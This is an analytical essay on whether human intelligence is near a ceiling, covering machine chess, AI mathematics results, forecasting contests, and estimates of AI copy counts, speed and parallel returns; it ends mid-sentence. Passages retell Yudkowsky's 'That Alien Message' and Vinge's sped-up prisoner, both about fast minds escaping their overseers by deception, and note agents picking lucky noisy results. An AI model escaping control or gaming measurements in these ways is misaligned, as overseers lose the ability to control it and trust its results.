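Even a perfectly efficient brain would only make the best possible use of 20 watts. A 200-megawatt data center has as much power as ten million brains, and it doesn't have to fit inside a skull, pass through a birth canal or run on scarce food. Its designers can also accept a short working life or early versions that fail completely. The biology of the brain doesn't show how much better a mind would think with more power, so the evidence has to come from what machines have done.

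### Chess, checkers and Go

Chess has the best measure of how far machines have passed people. Under the Elo rating system, the expected score of a player rated D points above an opponent is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76 percent, and 400 points gives 91 percent.

Magnus Carlsen, the top-rated human chess player, was rated about 2,840 in early 2026. His peak of 2,882, in 2014, is the highest rating any person has reached. Stockfish, the leading chess program, was rated about 3,650 by CCRL, a group of volunteers who test chess programs against each other. A gap of about 800 points implies an expected score of 99 percent for the stronger player, so Carlsen could expect about one draw in 50 games against Stockfish. Carlsen would have a similar lead over a good club player. The comparison is rough because the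 programs CCRL rates play only each other, and the two rating scales may no longer match.

Ratings at the top have been rising more slowly. One explanation is that perfect play ends in a draw, which nearly all experts believe but nobody has proved. Near perfection, even large improvements in play would then raise ratings only slightly. If a perfect player won 2 of 100 games against a strong program and drew the rest, it would score 51 percent, a lead of only 7 rating points. With 10 wins and 90 draws, the lead would be 35 points.

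Testers get around this by starting games from lopsided positions, where one side has to defend accurately to survive. Stockfish's developers measured a gain of up to 46 points this way when they released version 17 in 2024. So the programs were still improving after ordinary games had become a poor way to detect improvement. Chess results do seem to have a limit, but it is at least 800 points above the best human.

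Handicap games avoid the problem of draws between equals. When programs first overtook the best humans in the 1990s, removing one of the program's pawns was enough to give the human the advantage again. Scott Alexander reports on Astral Codex Ten that programs can now win with a handicap of up to 2.4 pawns. Programs are taking somewhat longer to overcome the loss of a third pawn than the first two, but not much. When Alexander asked the AI model Fable, its guess was that perfect play would be worth 3 to 5 pawns against a grandmaster and could never make up for starting without a queen. Alexander couldn't follow its reasoning, so this is weak evidence, but some material advantage is very likely large enough to protect a grandmaster from a perfect opponent.

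In checkers, which is simpler than chess, people have come close to perfect play. Marion Tinsley, the dominant champion of the twentieth century, lost fewer than ten serious games in more than 40 years. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so no machine could have improved much on Tinsley's results.

A machine can be superhuman at Go overall and still have weaknesses. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a program that could beat any professional. He used a trick whose threat the program missed but a person could have spotted easily. Researchers had discovered the trick by training another program to exploit the first.

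### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics has no rating scale, but it has old problems that many able people have failed to solve. AI settled three of them in 2026, each by showing that something specialists had doubted or been unable to find does exist.

The unit distance problem is to find the most pairs among n points on a flat surface that can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs. A carefully scaled square grid gives more, a number that grows slightly faster than n. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed positive number ε, the count stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026). For some fixed ε,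 arrangements of arbitrarily many points exceed Erdős's bound. Most specialists had expected the conjecture to be true.

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) is undone by the map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y). Near any point, such a map scales volumes by a factor equal to the determinant of a table of its derivatives. In the example, this factor is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever the factor is the same nonzero constant everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first.

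In July, a counterexample found with Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Checking a counterexample requires computing the map's Jacobian determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place, which shows that it has no inverse. Any specialist since 1939 could have done this if someone had thought of the counterexample. Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that it is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

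The invariant subspace problem concerns subspaces that a linear transformation maps into themselves. For example, a rotation of ordinary space keeps every point of its axis on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace. In any finite number of dimensions above one, if the coordinates can be complex numbers, every linear transformation has an invariant subspace other than the zero point alone or the whole space. The problem asks whether, in a Hilbert space, which extends ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions, every linear transformation that stretches vectors by at most some fixed factor has a closed subspace of this kind.

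CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026) recounts that Per Enflo and Charles Read had already built transformations with no such subspace in Banach spaces, where the geometry can be less regular. Nobody had built one in a Hilbert space, and in 2023 Enflo and C. W. Neville posted drafts arguing that none exists there. On November 5, 2026, Claude read an OpenAI draft about a weaker version of the problem, and it had a counterexample by November 14.

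Claude's five-page argument starts with transformations that send every vector to zero when applied enough times. It places them in larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces and joins the pieces with very small disturbances, as Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) explains. In the limit, this produces a transformation with no invariant subspace of the required kind, acting on an infinite-dimensional space. In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself rebuilt the formal version, ran it through three proof checkers and confirmed that it answers the question about Hilbert spaces, not the easier one about Banach spaces.

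These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the best mathematicians were near the limit of what can be found. Many able people had decades to find the five-page proof, and Claude found it nine days after reading the draft. A defender of the ceiling claim could still be right that Claude reads faster and tires less than a mathematician but doesn't think any better, and that a person might have found the proof.

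Famous successes are also a biased sample, because companies have little reason to announce the problems their models fail to solve. A fixed set of problems is a fairer test. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the best AI scored 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a set of research problems the models had not seen before, which put it below top mathematicians. That test predates the Jacobian and Hilbert space results, so it is weak evidence about the newest models, but it does show that an AI can solve a problem that defeated everyone and still miss others that specialists can solve.

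The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of computer code. In the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said he did not yet understand it, though he trusted the computer's check. A machine produced the proof before people did, but they may eventually understand every step, as Deutsch would predict.

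### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of about 2,500 very hard questions written by experts in dozens of fields. In early 2025, Phan and colleagues reported in *Humanity's Last Exam* that the best model scored 8 percent on the full set. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

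The rise is enormous, but it slightly overstates the change. The test's makers kept only questions that the models of the time got wrong, so the starting score was low by design, and tools help raise the score. Fable 5.2 is far ahead of any one person in breadth, since no individual comes close to knowing all the fields. The test can't show whether it is also ahead of each expert in that expert's own subject, because the expert's answer is the one counted as correct. A model that knew more than the expert would get no extra credit, and might lose a mark if the expert was mistaken. FutureHouse, a research laboratory, estimated in 2025 that 29 percent of the chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research. The test's makers have since produced a refined version with 1,000 questions.

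### Forecasting world events

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting still holds as of December 2026, though it is much closer to failing than it was. The best AI systems now match professional forecasters, but no good test has yet shown them clearly outperforming a team of forecasters.

The most careful comparison comes from the forecasting site Metaculus, which pits ten professionals against the ten best AI systems, or bots. It picks the bots by their results on other questions, so that luck on the shared ones can't get a bot into the team. In the spring 2026 season the two teams shared 99 questions, such as how much gasoline would cost in April. The professionals had three days for each one and could read each other's forecasts and comments. Bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus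 took the median forecast of each team on yes-or-no questions and scored the bots by

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
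| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that where the professionals gave the right outcome a 50 percent chance, the bots typically gave it about 41 percent. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, reports the newest score, −0.26, which corresponds to 49.9 percent. The professionals' lead is far too small to distinguish from luck, and so is the bots' improvement since spring. When Wilson ranked people and bots together, professionals took the top four places but only six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. Adding more bots did not help, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

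Bots have done better in open competition. On September 5, 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winning AI's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Cup entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world, so this is weaker evidence than the match against professionals.

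A third comparison uses superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that several systems performed statistically on par with them. The best, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets (where people bet on events and the prices serve as probability estimates) and similar sites. But the superforecasters had last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the institute had to estimate statistically how they would have done on newer questions.

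Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, objected strongly. *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters in the 2024 round rarely updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although teams do better than individuals. The lack of teamwork matters because Narayanan and Kapoor were most confident in their prediction about teams. Good Judgment also suspects that bots copy the market. On one earlier version of the test, forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen.

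It is reasonable to suspect that AI forecasters copy market prices, but copying does not fully explain their results. Dominus (2026), writing on a forecasting forum, compared all 527 entrants on ForecastBench with the market prices they had been shown. By August 11, none had clearly beaten the price after Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the little-known group Vaticinus Research, is more favorable to human forecasters. It finds that superforecasters add at least ten times as much information to the price as ordinary AI models do, but it had only one round of human forecasts to work with.

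*Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (Good Judgment, 2026) reports that superforecasters predicted 16 US Senate races in November 2026 more accurately than the prediction market Polymarket. Their average squared error was 0.086, against 0.101 for Polymarket, if the Democrat wins the undecided race in Alaska. The races were all held on the same day, so they are not independent tests. The superforecasters were more confident than the market in the Democrats in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and one correct hunch about the national mood could account for all three. The comparison did not include an AI.

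Speed accounts for some of the bots' progress. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. A year earlier, he thought AI could not compete with the best human forecasters. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. People often use judgment because they lack the time for a full analysis, and time limits a machine less.

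A tie between bots and people fits both sides' theories, because bots should catch up whether or not people are close to the limit. The scores would look the same for a season or two before bots either stopped improving or passed people. Alexander estimates how much room for improvement remains, and admits he is guessing. On a scale where professionals score about 35 and a perfect forecaster would score 100, he puts the best human team at 40 to 50, which implies that ordinary professionals are short of the limit. He then extrapolates from past advances in forecasting and from chess, and gets possible maximum scores of 56, 65 and 85.

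Even the highest of these would look modest in practice. Suppose a market gives an event a 50 percent chance and the event then happens. Alexander estimates that a forecaster with a score of 56 would on average have said 54 percent, and one with a score of 85 would have said 62 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that four percentage points is not a meaningful advantage. An advantage of twelve points would be meaningful, at least to anyone trading on the forecasts.

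Existing tests also leave out the forecasts most useful for planning. A government deciding on a policy wants to compare what would happen with and without it. About a year ago, AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and experts at the Forecasting Research Institute think it is still behind top superforecasters, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Forecasts over several years are even harder to test, because good AI forecasters have not existed long enough.

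### What remains of the ceiling claim

The ceiling claim does not hold in every field. Chess programs play far better than the best people, and AI has found things in mathematics that generations of specialists missed. The claim was roughly true of checkers, and it may be true of short-term forecasting, where another year or two of scores should help settle the question. If the bots' score rises well above zero and stays there, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction will have failed.

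For much of what people do, nobody has a good way to measure how close they come to the limit. Writing is one of Narayanan's examples of a limit, and he said on a podcast from the EFF, a digital rights group, that it isn't clear what being a better writer would mean. But without knowing that, nobody can tell how close people are to the best possible writing. He also doubts that any text could persuade people of something they never wanted to believe. Persuasion is easier to test, at least for small changes of opinion. Running a company, negotiating a treaty and choosing which scientific question to work on are hard to score, because each case is different and luck affects the result. These abilities are also among those that would matter most in a struggle for power.

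The results in games and mathematics don't refute Chollet's version of the claim, because it is about learning efficiency rather than skill. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in training. A person would have to play about 170 games a day for 80 years to match that. People may well be near the limit in learning from a few games of Go, but AlphaGo Zero still plays better than they do.

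## How many copies could run, and how fast

AlphaGo Zero needed 4.9 million games of practice, but its developers had to train it only once. Any copy they made afterward played just as well from its first game. Language models can be copied in the same way, so the developer of the first human-level AI could soon have a great many copies of it.

### Training and running

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones. Its file stores numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions. In training, the model predicts the next token of a text, and the training program calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error and adjusts it slightly, repeating this for trillions of tokens. Once trained, the model only uses the finished parameters to produce one token after another.

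Producing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training on a token takes about six, because working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much computation as making the prediction. Producing a token therefore takes about a third as much computation as training on one. But running a copy takes far less computation than training mainly because training uses so many tokens. A copy that writes 10 tokens a second would need about 95,000 years to write 30 trillion, roughly the number some large models have trained on.

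Copying an AI model takes little time. A trillion parameters of one byte each take up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second network link can carry in about 13 minutes. Often the developer doesn't have to copy the parameters, because one set loaded onto a group of chips can run many copies of the model at once.

### Karnofsky's estimate

The best-known estimate comes from Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He imagined an AI, built in about 2036, that could do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. He asked how many copies its developer could run with as much computation as its training took.

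Karnofsky took his inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, who used comparisons with the brain and other biological quantities to estimate how much computation such an AI would need. He assumed 10^30 operations to train it and 10^14 operations per second to run one copy. The rest is a division:

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years

That is enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each. Karnofsky puts this at more than 1,000 times Google's staff, or 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. He calls it a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more chips and look for ways to run on less computation.

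Both inputs are guesses. The compute assumed for running each copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate of 10^15 operations per second, which Carlsmith also thought would probably match a brain. Using 10^15 and leaving the training compute unchanged reduces the estimate to 32 million copies. Karnofsky chose figures that suit an early arrival date. He notes that Cotra's central assumptions would give a larger population than his, because they also increase the compute needed for training. The estimate implies that, if the compute needed to run each copy stays the same, the more compute it takes to train a human-level AI, the more copies its developer can run on the day it is finished.

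### The same calculation for a language model

The rules for language models give a much lower number. Training costs about 6 × parameters × training tokens, and running costs about 2 × parameters for each token produced. Dividing one by the other shows how many tokens of work the training budget could buy:

(6 × parameters × training tokens) ÷ (2 × parameters) = 3 × training tokens

The size of the model cancels out, so a model trained on 30 trillion tokens could generate 90 trillion tokens of work with the compute used to train it. If each copy produces 10 tokens a second, about three times the speed of speech, that is 9 trillion seconds of work, or about 285,000 years. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because nobody knows how much training a human-level AI would need or how many tokens it would write to do an hour's work.

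Karnofsky's answer is about 1,100 times larger, entirely because his figures imply more training. If his copies also produce 10 tokens a second, each can have 5 trillion parameters at 10^14 operations per second. Training a model of that size with 10^30 operations would take about 33 quadrillion tokens, or 1,100 times 30 trillion.

In an interview with Limitless, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel said that training compute for leading models had grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. At that rate, developers could go from training a 5-trillion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens to a training run of Karnofsky's 10^30 operations in about five years. But they usually spend part of any extra computation on making the model larger, so each copy needs more computation to run. If the number of parameters and the number of training tokens both grew 33-fold, the number of copies that could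 run would also grow 33-fold, to about 9.5 million.

| Assumptions | Copies running for a year |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky: 10^30 operations to train, 10^14 per second to run | 317 million |
| 10^30 operations to train, 10^15 per second to run | 32 million |
| 10^30 operations to train, model size and training text both 33 times larger, 10 tokens a second | 9.5 million |
| 30 trillion training tokens, 10 tokens a second | 285,000 |
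| 30 trillion training tokens, 100 tokens a second | 28,500 |

An older forecast, Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, falls near the top of this range. It predicts a workforce more than 100,000 times the size of a leading AI company's few hundred researchers, or tens of millions.

All these figures are for copies running for a year. Developers usually train a model in months, so the chips they use for training could run more copies at once. In the illustration, if training took three months, those chips could run 1.14 million copies at once for as long as the developer used them to run copies.

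### What a copy costs in 2026

These estimates assume that a copy can do human-level work with modest computation. A common objection is that reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering, need far more. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 cost roughly $3,000 per puzzle on a test that Chollet designed, because OpenAI ran it 1,024 times on each one. If every piece of human-level work took that many attempts, 285,000 copies would do the work of fewer than 300 people.

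Prices in 2026 make the objection look too pessimistic, but it still has some force. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that in October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same figures. If a tenth of the researchers used at least $23,000 worth and another four-tenths at least $2,400, the average was at least $3,260 a day, or about $70 for each hour an agent ran.

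That is roughly half of the $150 an hour that METR (2026), a research group that tests AI agents, uses as the price of skilled human labor on a similar kind of work. It is also far more than the 90 cents an hour that a copy in the illustration would cost, writing 10 tokens a second at $25 per million tokens. Working agents write faster than that, and they also reread long files and records of their earlier work. If human-level agents used nearly 80 times as much computation as the copies in the illustration, as these prices suggest, the training budget would run only about 3,600 of them for a year.

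The world's stock of chips also limits how many copies could run. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, so one chip that never sat idle could run ten of Karnofsky's copies, and all 317 million would need about 32 million chips. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. That would have been too few for all of Karnofsky's copies, but enough for a few million if human-level AI had existed and needed as little computing power as he assumed.

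Actual numbers are even smaller, though they are rising fast. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title, the company's agents ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday in mid-August. The October figure of 5.7 is equivalent to about 1,900 agents running around the clock for every 1,000 researchers. By then more than two-thirds of the researchers had at least four agents running at once, and more than a tenth had at least 16. Hyperdimensional's essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted in February that the effective workforces of the leading companies would reach tens of thousands within a year or two, and then hundreds of thousands.

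Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that an agent-workday measures how long agents run, not how much a person would have produced in that time. An agent that spends eight hours failing at a task adds a full day to the total.

Forethought's *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* estimates that the total cognitive labor of AI models is growing more than twentyfold a year, counting both better models and more chips. If growth slowed to twentyfold every two years, the total would still rise about 3 million times in a decade. A limit at human-level intelligence would eventually end the part of this growth that comes from more intelligent models, but developers could still find ways to run the same model on less computation, and so run more copies.

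### The speed of one copy

A developer can spend the same budget on many slow copies or fewer fast ones, but a single copy can run only so fast.

One limit is memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory. To produce each token, a chip has to read every parameter that the token uses. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so if a model uses 50 billion one-byte parameters for each token, one copy can write at most 67 tokens a second. The chip could do the arithmetic for 10,000 tokens a second. Developers use the spare capacity to run many copies at once, producing a token for each copy every time the chip reads the parameters.

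Present hardware is better suited to running many moderately fast copies than one very fast copy. A developer who wants one very fast copy can divide the model's parameters among many chips, so that each chip reads only a small part of them. But each chip then serves fewer copies and has to exchange results with the others, so every token takes more chip time.

Even 67 tokens a second is about 20 times as fast as a person speaks. That doesn't make the model 20 times as fast at a job, because it may write thousands of tokens of reasoning to reach a conclusion that a person sees at a glance. Agents also have to wait for programs to run, web pages to load and small models to train, and thinking faster doesn't shorten those waits. Suppose a three-hour job consists of two hours of thought and one hour of waiting for software tests. An agent that thinks ten times as fast needs only 12 minutes for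 the thought but still waits an hour for the tests, so it finishes the job 2.5 times as fast as a person. Faster computers and shorter tests would shorten the wait, but a more intelligent agent would shorten it only by needing fewer tests.

### Patel's figures

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, he writes that current AIs work at about 10 times human speed. Because automated researchers would also work nights and weekends, he concludes that each would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a person.

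The arithmetic is nearly right. A week has 168 hours, which is 4.2 times a 40-hour working week, and 10 × 4.2 is 42. The factor of 10 is harder to check because the speedup varies with the task. De Neufville's comparison of half an hour with a week implies a factor of about 80 for background research, but the factor would be close to 1 for a job that is nearly all waiting.

Failures reduce the advantage further. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. Suppose an agent spends 18 minutes on a three-hour task, which is ten times human speed, and succeeds 46 percent of the time. If every failure were obvious and each new attempt had the same chance of success, a success would take 39 minutes on average, and the agent would be 4.6 times as fast as a person.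 If someone had to spend 30 minutes checking each attempt, a success would take about 104 minutes, and the agent would be only 1.7 times as fast.

These assumptions are generous in one respect, because an agent that fails at a task once is likely to fail at it again. Agents also often need help to succeed. OpenAI found that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the six months before its September report.

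METR compared agents and people by cost instead of time. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that each further 1 percent improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or $2,400 of labor. In July 2026, METR gave agents more than $10,000 each to improve on a record of about 85 seconds. The best agents matched people only on budgets of up to about $3,000. Above that, human labor was more cost-effective.

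Most of those runs spent 70 to 90 percent of their money on experiments, though METR thinks a better setup would have wasted less. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran the final versions they had produced, because the models had only picked out lucky results from a noisy measurement. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, and developers have released stronger models since. The results fit a pattern in which agents do well on small budgets and then run out of useful ideas, so fast work on a short task is poor evidence that an agent would be fast on a long project.

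Progress at a whole company has sped up much less than the work of individual agents. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes an 11-week METR investigation inside Anthropic. METR's best guess was that by October 2026 the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), at least on easily measured tasks. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public report.

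A doubling of progress is compatible with a much larger speedup for each agent, since agents compete for chips and extra workers get in each other's way. Patel's 50-fold figure also describes future AIs that are as good at research as the best people. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says present models are still worse than people at almost everything because they lack basic abilities to learn on the job. Ten times human speed is therefore a reasonable guess for the tasks that agents already do well. The 50-fold figure is plausible for a human-level AI only if most of its work is thinking and it seldom has to wait.

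### What extra speed would achieve

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* describes much larger differences in speed. The stars begin to flicker, one each second, and over about seven weeks they transmit a message of some 4 million bits. People work out that it is a picture from another universe. The next picture comes ten years later, and by the time the third arrives, people have deduced much of the other universe's physics.

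The senders are slow and not very intelligent, and humanity's universe is a simulation on their computer. A million years pass before the aliens explain how to signal back. People then spend about 3.5 million years, or thirty minutes for the aliens, learning the aliens' psychology and persuading them to grant access to the alien internet. They solve the aliens' version of protein folding in about a century and trick one alien into mixing vials that arrive by mail. The mixture produces tiny machines that build better machines, and humanity can then act at its own speed. This all takes half a billion human years, or three alien days.

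Yudkowsky's stated moral is that even Einstein was nowhere near the limit of what anyone can learn from a given amount of data. An invented story can't establish this, because its author decides how much each picture reveals.

The story comes close to describing a human-level limit. The average IQ in it is 140 and people like Einstein are common, so the population is smarter than the real one, but nobody needs to be smarter than the smartest people who have lived. Their advantage comes mostly from time and numbers. The story's weakness is how large a speed advantage it assumes. Half a billion years in three days is a factor of about 60 billion. An AI that thought ten times as fast as a person would get only a month of thought in the same three days, and the aliens would have had plenty of time to notice the vials.

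The example of a sped-up dog, which Walsh borrowed from Vinge, seems to support the opposite view. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. He used the example to distinguish "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running faster, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He expected the strong kind to bring the greatest changes.

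Vinge nevertheless thought the weak kind would be hard to contain. He imagined a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Each week outside would give the prisoner about 19,000 years to devise advice that seemed helpful but would lead to an escape. Vinge added that such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. The prisoner would also have to be extremely patient, since if a captor took a minute to answer, the prisoner would wait nearly two years.

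The dog example is a weaker objection when applied to a mind already at human level, since a thousand years of human thought have produced calculus and much else. But that progress involved many people who learned from experience and taught one another. Vinge's doubt still applies to present AI because a model's parameters do not change while it works. The model begins each new job with the same abilities as before, plus any notes it has kept, and a thousand years of such work might add only more notes. Human-level AI would have to learn as well as a skilled worker does, and an AI that could do this would gain much more from extra speed.

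### Copying skills and memories

In a post on Noahpinion, Smith gives another reason the number of AI copies could grow quickly. The supply of human minds depends on the birth rate, which governments have not learned how to raise by much, but AI is ordinary physical capital, so a society can make more of it by reinvesting part of what it produces. He compares this to discovering a way to manufacture more land in any city.

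If a country needs 100,000 more doctors and each takes ten years to train, it has to pay for a million student-years and wait a decade. A developer that teaches a model the same skills pays for the training once, however many copies it runs. A company that needs chemists this month and tax lawyers next month can also use the same chips for both.

Copies can start partway through a job. A working agent's state is its parameters plus the text it has read and written so far, and a developer can save both. If one agent spends an hour studying a large program, the developer can start a thousand copies from that point, each with everything the first agent read and wrote during the hour. An employer can't hire a thousand people who have all just studied the same program and understood it in the same way.

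Combining what different copies learn is much harder. A thousand agents that spend a day on a thousand problems end up with separate memories that nobody can simply add together. One method is to have each agent write a report. If each report is one page of about 700 tokens, a model with enough working memory can read all 700,000 tokens in minutes, while a person would need more than a day without sleep. The other method is to train the model further on records of what the copies did. Every later copy then has the lessons in its parameters, but this takes longer and can damage skills the model already had.

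Copies of a model share its faults as well as its skills. The trick that beat the Go program in 2023 would have worked against every identical copy of it. A fraud that fools one of a company's 100,000 human employees will probably fail with many of the others, but a message that fools one of 100,000 copies of a model may fool nearly all of them. However, the developer can replace every copy within hours once it has trained a corrected version.

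## What extra copies should add, in theory

The speedup from using 100,000 copies of a human-level AI depends on how easily the job can be divided. The copies could finish 100,000 tax returns almost 100,000 times as fast as one copy could, because each can do one return without waiting for the others. Most large projects are harder to divide, and computer scientists and economists have several formulas for how much the extra workers add.

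### Steps that have to wait

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the steps of a job that have to follow one another limit how fast the whole job can go. If N workers can share a fraction f of the work equally and the rest has to happen in sequence, the speedup is

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ N)

If 5 percent of a job is sequential, 100 copies finish it 16.8 times as fast as one copy, and 10,000 copies 19.96 times as fast. The speedup stays below 20 times however many copies are added.

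The same arithmetic applies when AI speeds up only part of a process. Thorstad uses it to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion. If designers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's components but not the rest, the algorithm gets at most ten times faster. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies it to science. If AI made 40 percent of scientific work 90 times as fast, the work as a whole would go only about 1.65 times as fast.

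Faster copies can raise the limit if the sequential 5 percent consists of thinking. If each copy thinks ten times as fast as a person, the limit rises from 20 times the speed of one person to 200 times. But if the sequential part consists of waiting for a chemical reaction or a court date, the limit stays at 20.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the job stays the same size. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people with more processors usually take on larger jobs, and that the sequential part often doesn't grow with them. Suppose 10,000 copies finish a job in an hour, with 3 minutes spent on sequential steps and 57 minutes on work they share. One copy would need about 9,500 hours to do the same job. So 10,000 copies might not break into one computer network much sooner than 100 would, but they could attack 100 times as many networks.

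### Crowding

Even when no step has to wait, workers duplicate each other's efforts and spend time keeping each other informed. Economists usually describe this with a single exponent:

rate of progress = (number of workers)^λ

The exponent λ measures the returns to parallel work. At λ = 1, workers don't get in each other's way, and 10,000 of them make progress 10,000 times as fast as one. At λ = 0.7 they are about 631 times as fast, and at λ = 0.5 they are 100 times as fast.

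When λ is low, extra workers add very little output. In an essay on running agents in parallel, Naam calculates that doubling the output takes 4 times the input at an exponent of 0.5, 32 times at 0.2 and 1,024 times at 0.1. Logarithmic returns are weaker still. Each tenfold increase in workers adds the same amount, so going from 100,000 workers to a million adds only as much output as going from 10 to 100.

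Because of crowding, speeding up copies helps more than adding copies. At λ = 0.5, a thousand copies working at human speed progress about 32 times as fast as one person. A hundred copies that each work ten times as fast put in the same total hours but progress 100 times as fast, because crowding depends on the number of copies, not their speed. This assumes that their experiments speed up too.

Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, doubts that any fixed λ can hold for very large numbers of researchers. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. However many engineers join the team, they will not double the factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before starting on the next. Any positive λ implies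 that a large enough team could double it in that time.

In Trammell's alternative, the tools for dividing and recombining work limit how many researchers can be useful at once, and any beyond that number add nothing until the tools improve. Trammell thinks copies of an AI may be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share code and records without years of training. That could raise the limit a great deal, but only once. So λ could be higher or lower for copies than for people, and only experiments with teams of agents can show which.

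### The best of many tries

Copies can each attempt a whole job instead of dividing it, and the developer can keep the best result. If the quality of the attempts follows a bell curve, the best of N attempts is roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average. More exact figures are 2.5 standard deviations for 100 attempts, 3.85 for 10,000 and 4.86 for a million. Going from 10,000 attempts to a million therefore improves the expected best by only about one standard deviation.

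Someone also has to recognize the best attempt. If a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with true quality, the attempt the judge picks will on average be 0.3 times as far above the mean as the best one. With a million attempts, the pick would average about 1.46 standard deviations above the mean, slightly less than a perfect judge would get from ten attempts.

Numbers help far more when an attempt either works or fails and checking it is easy. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is

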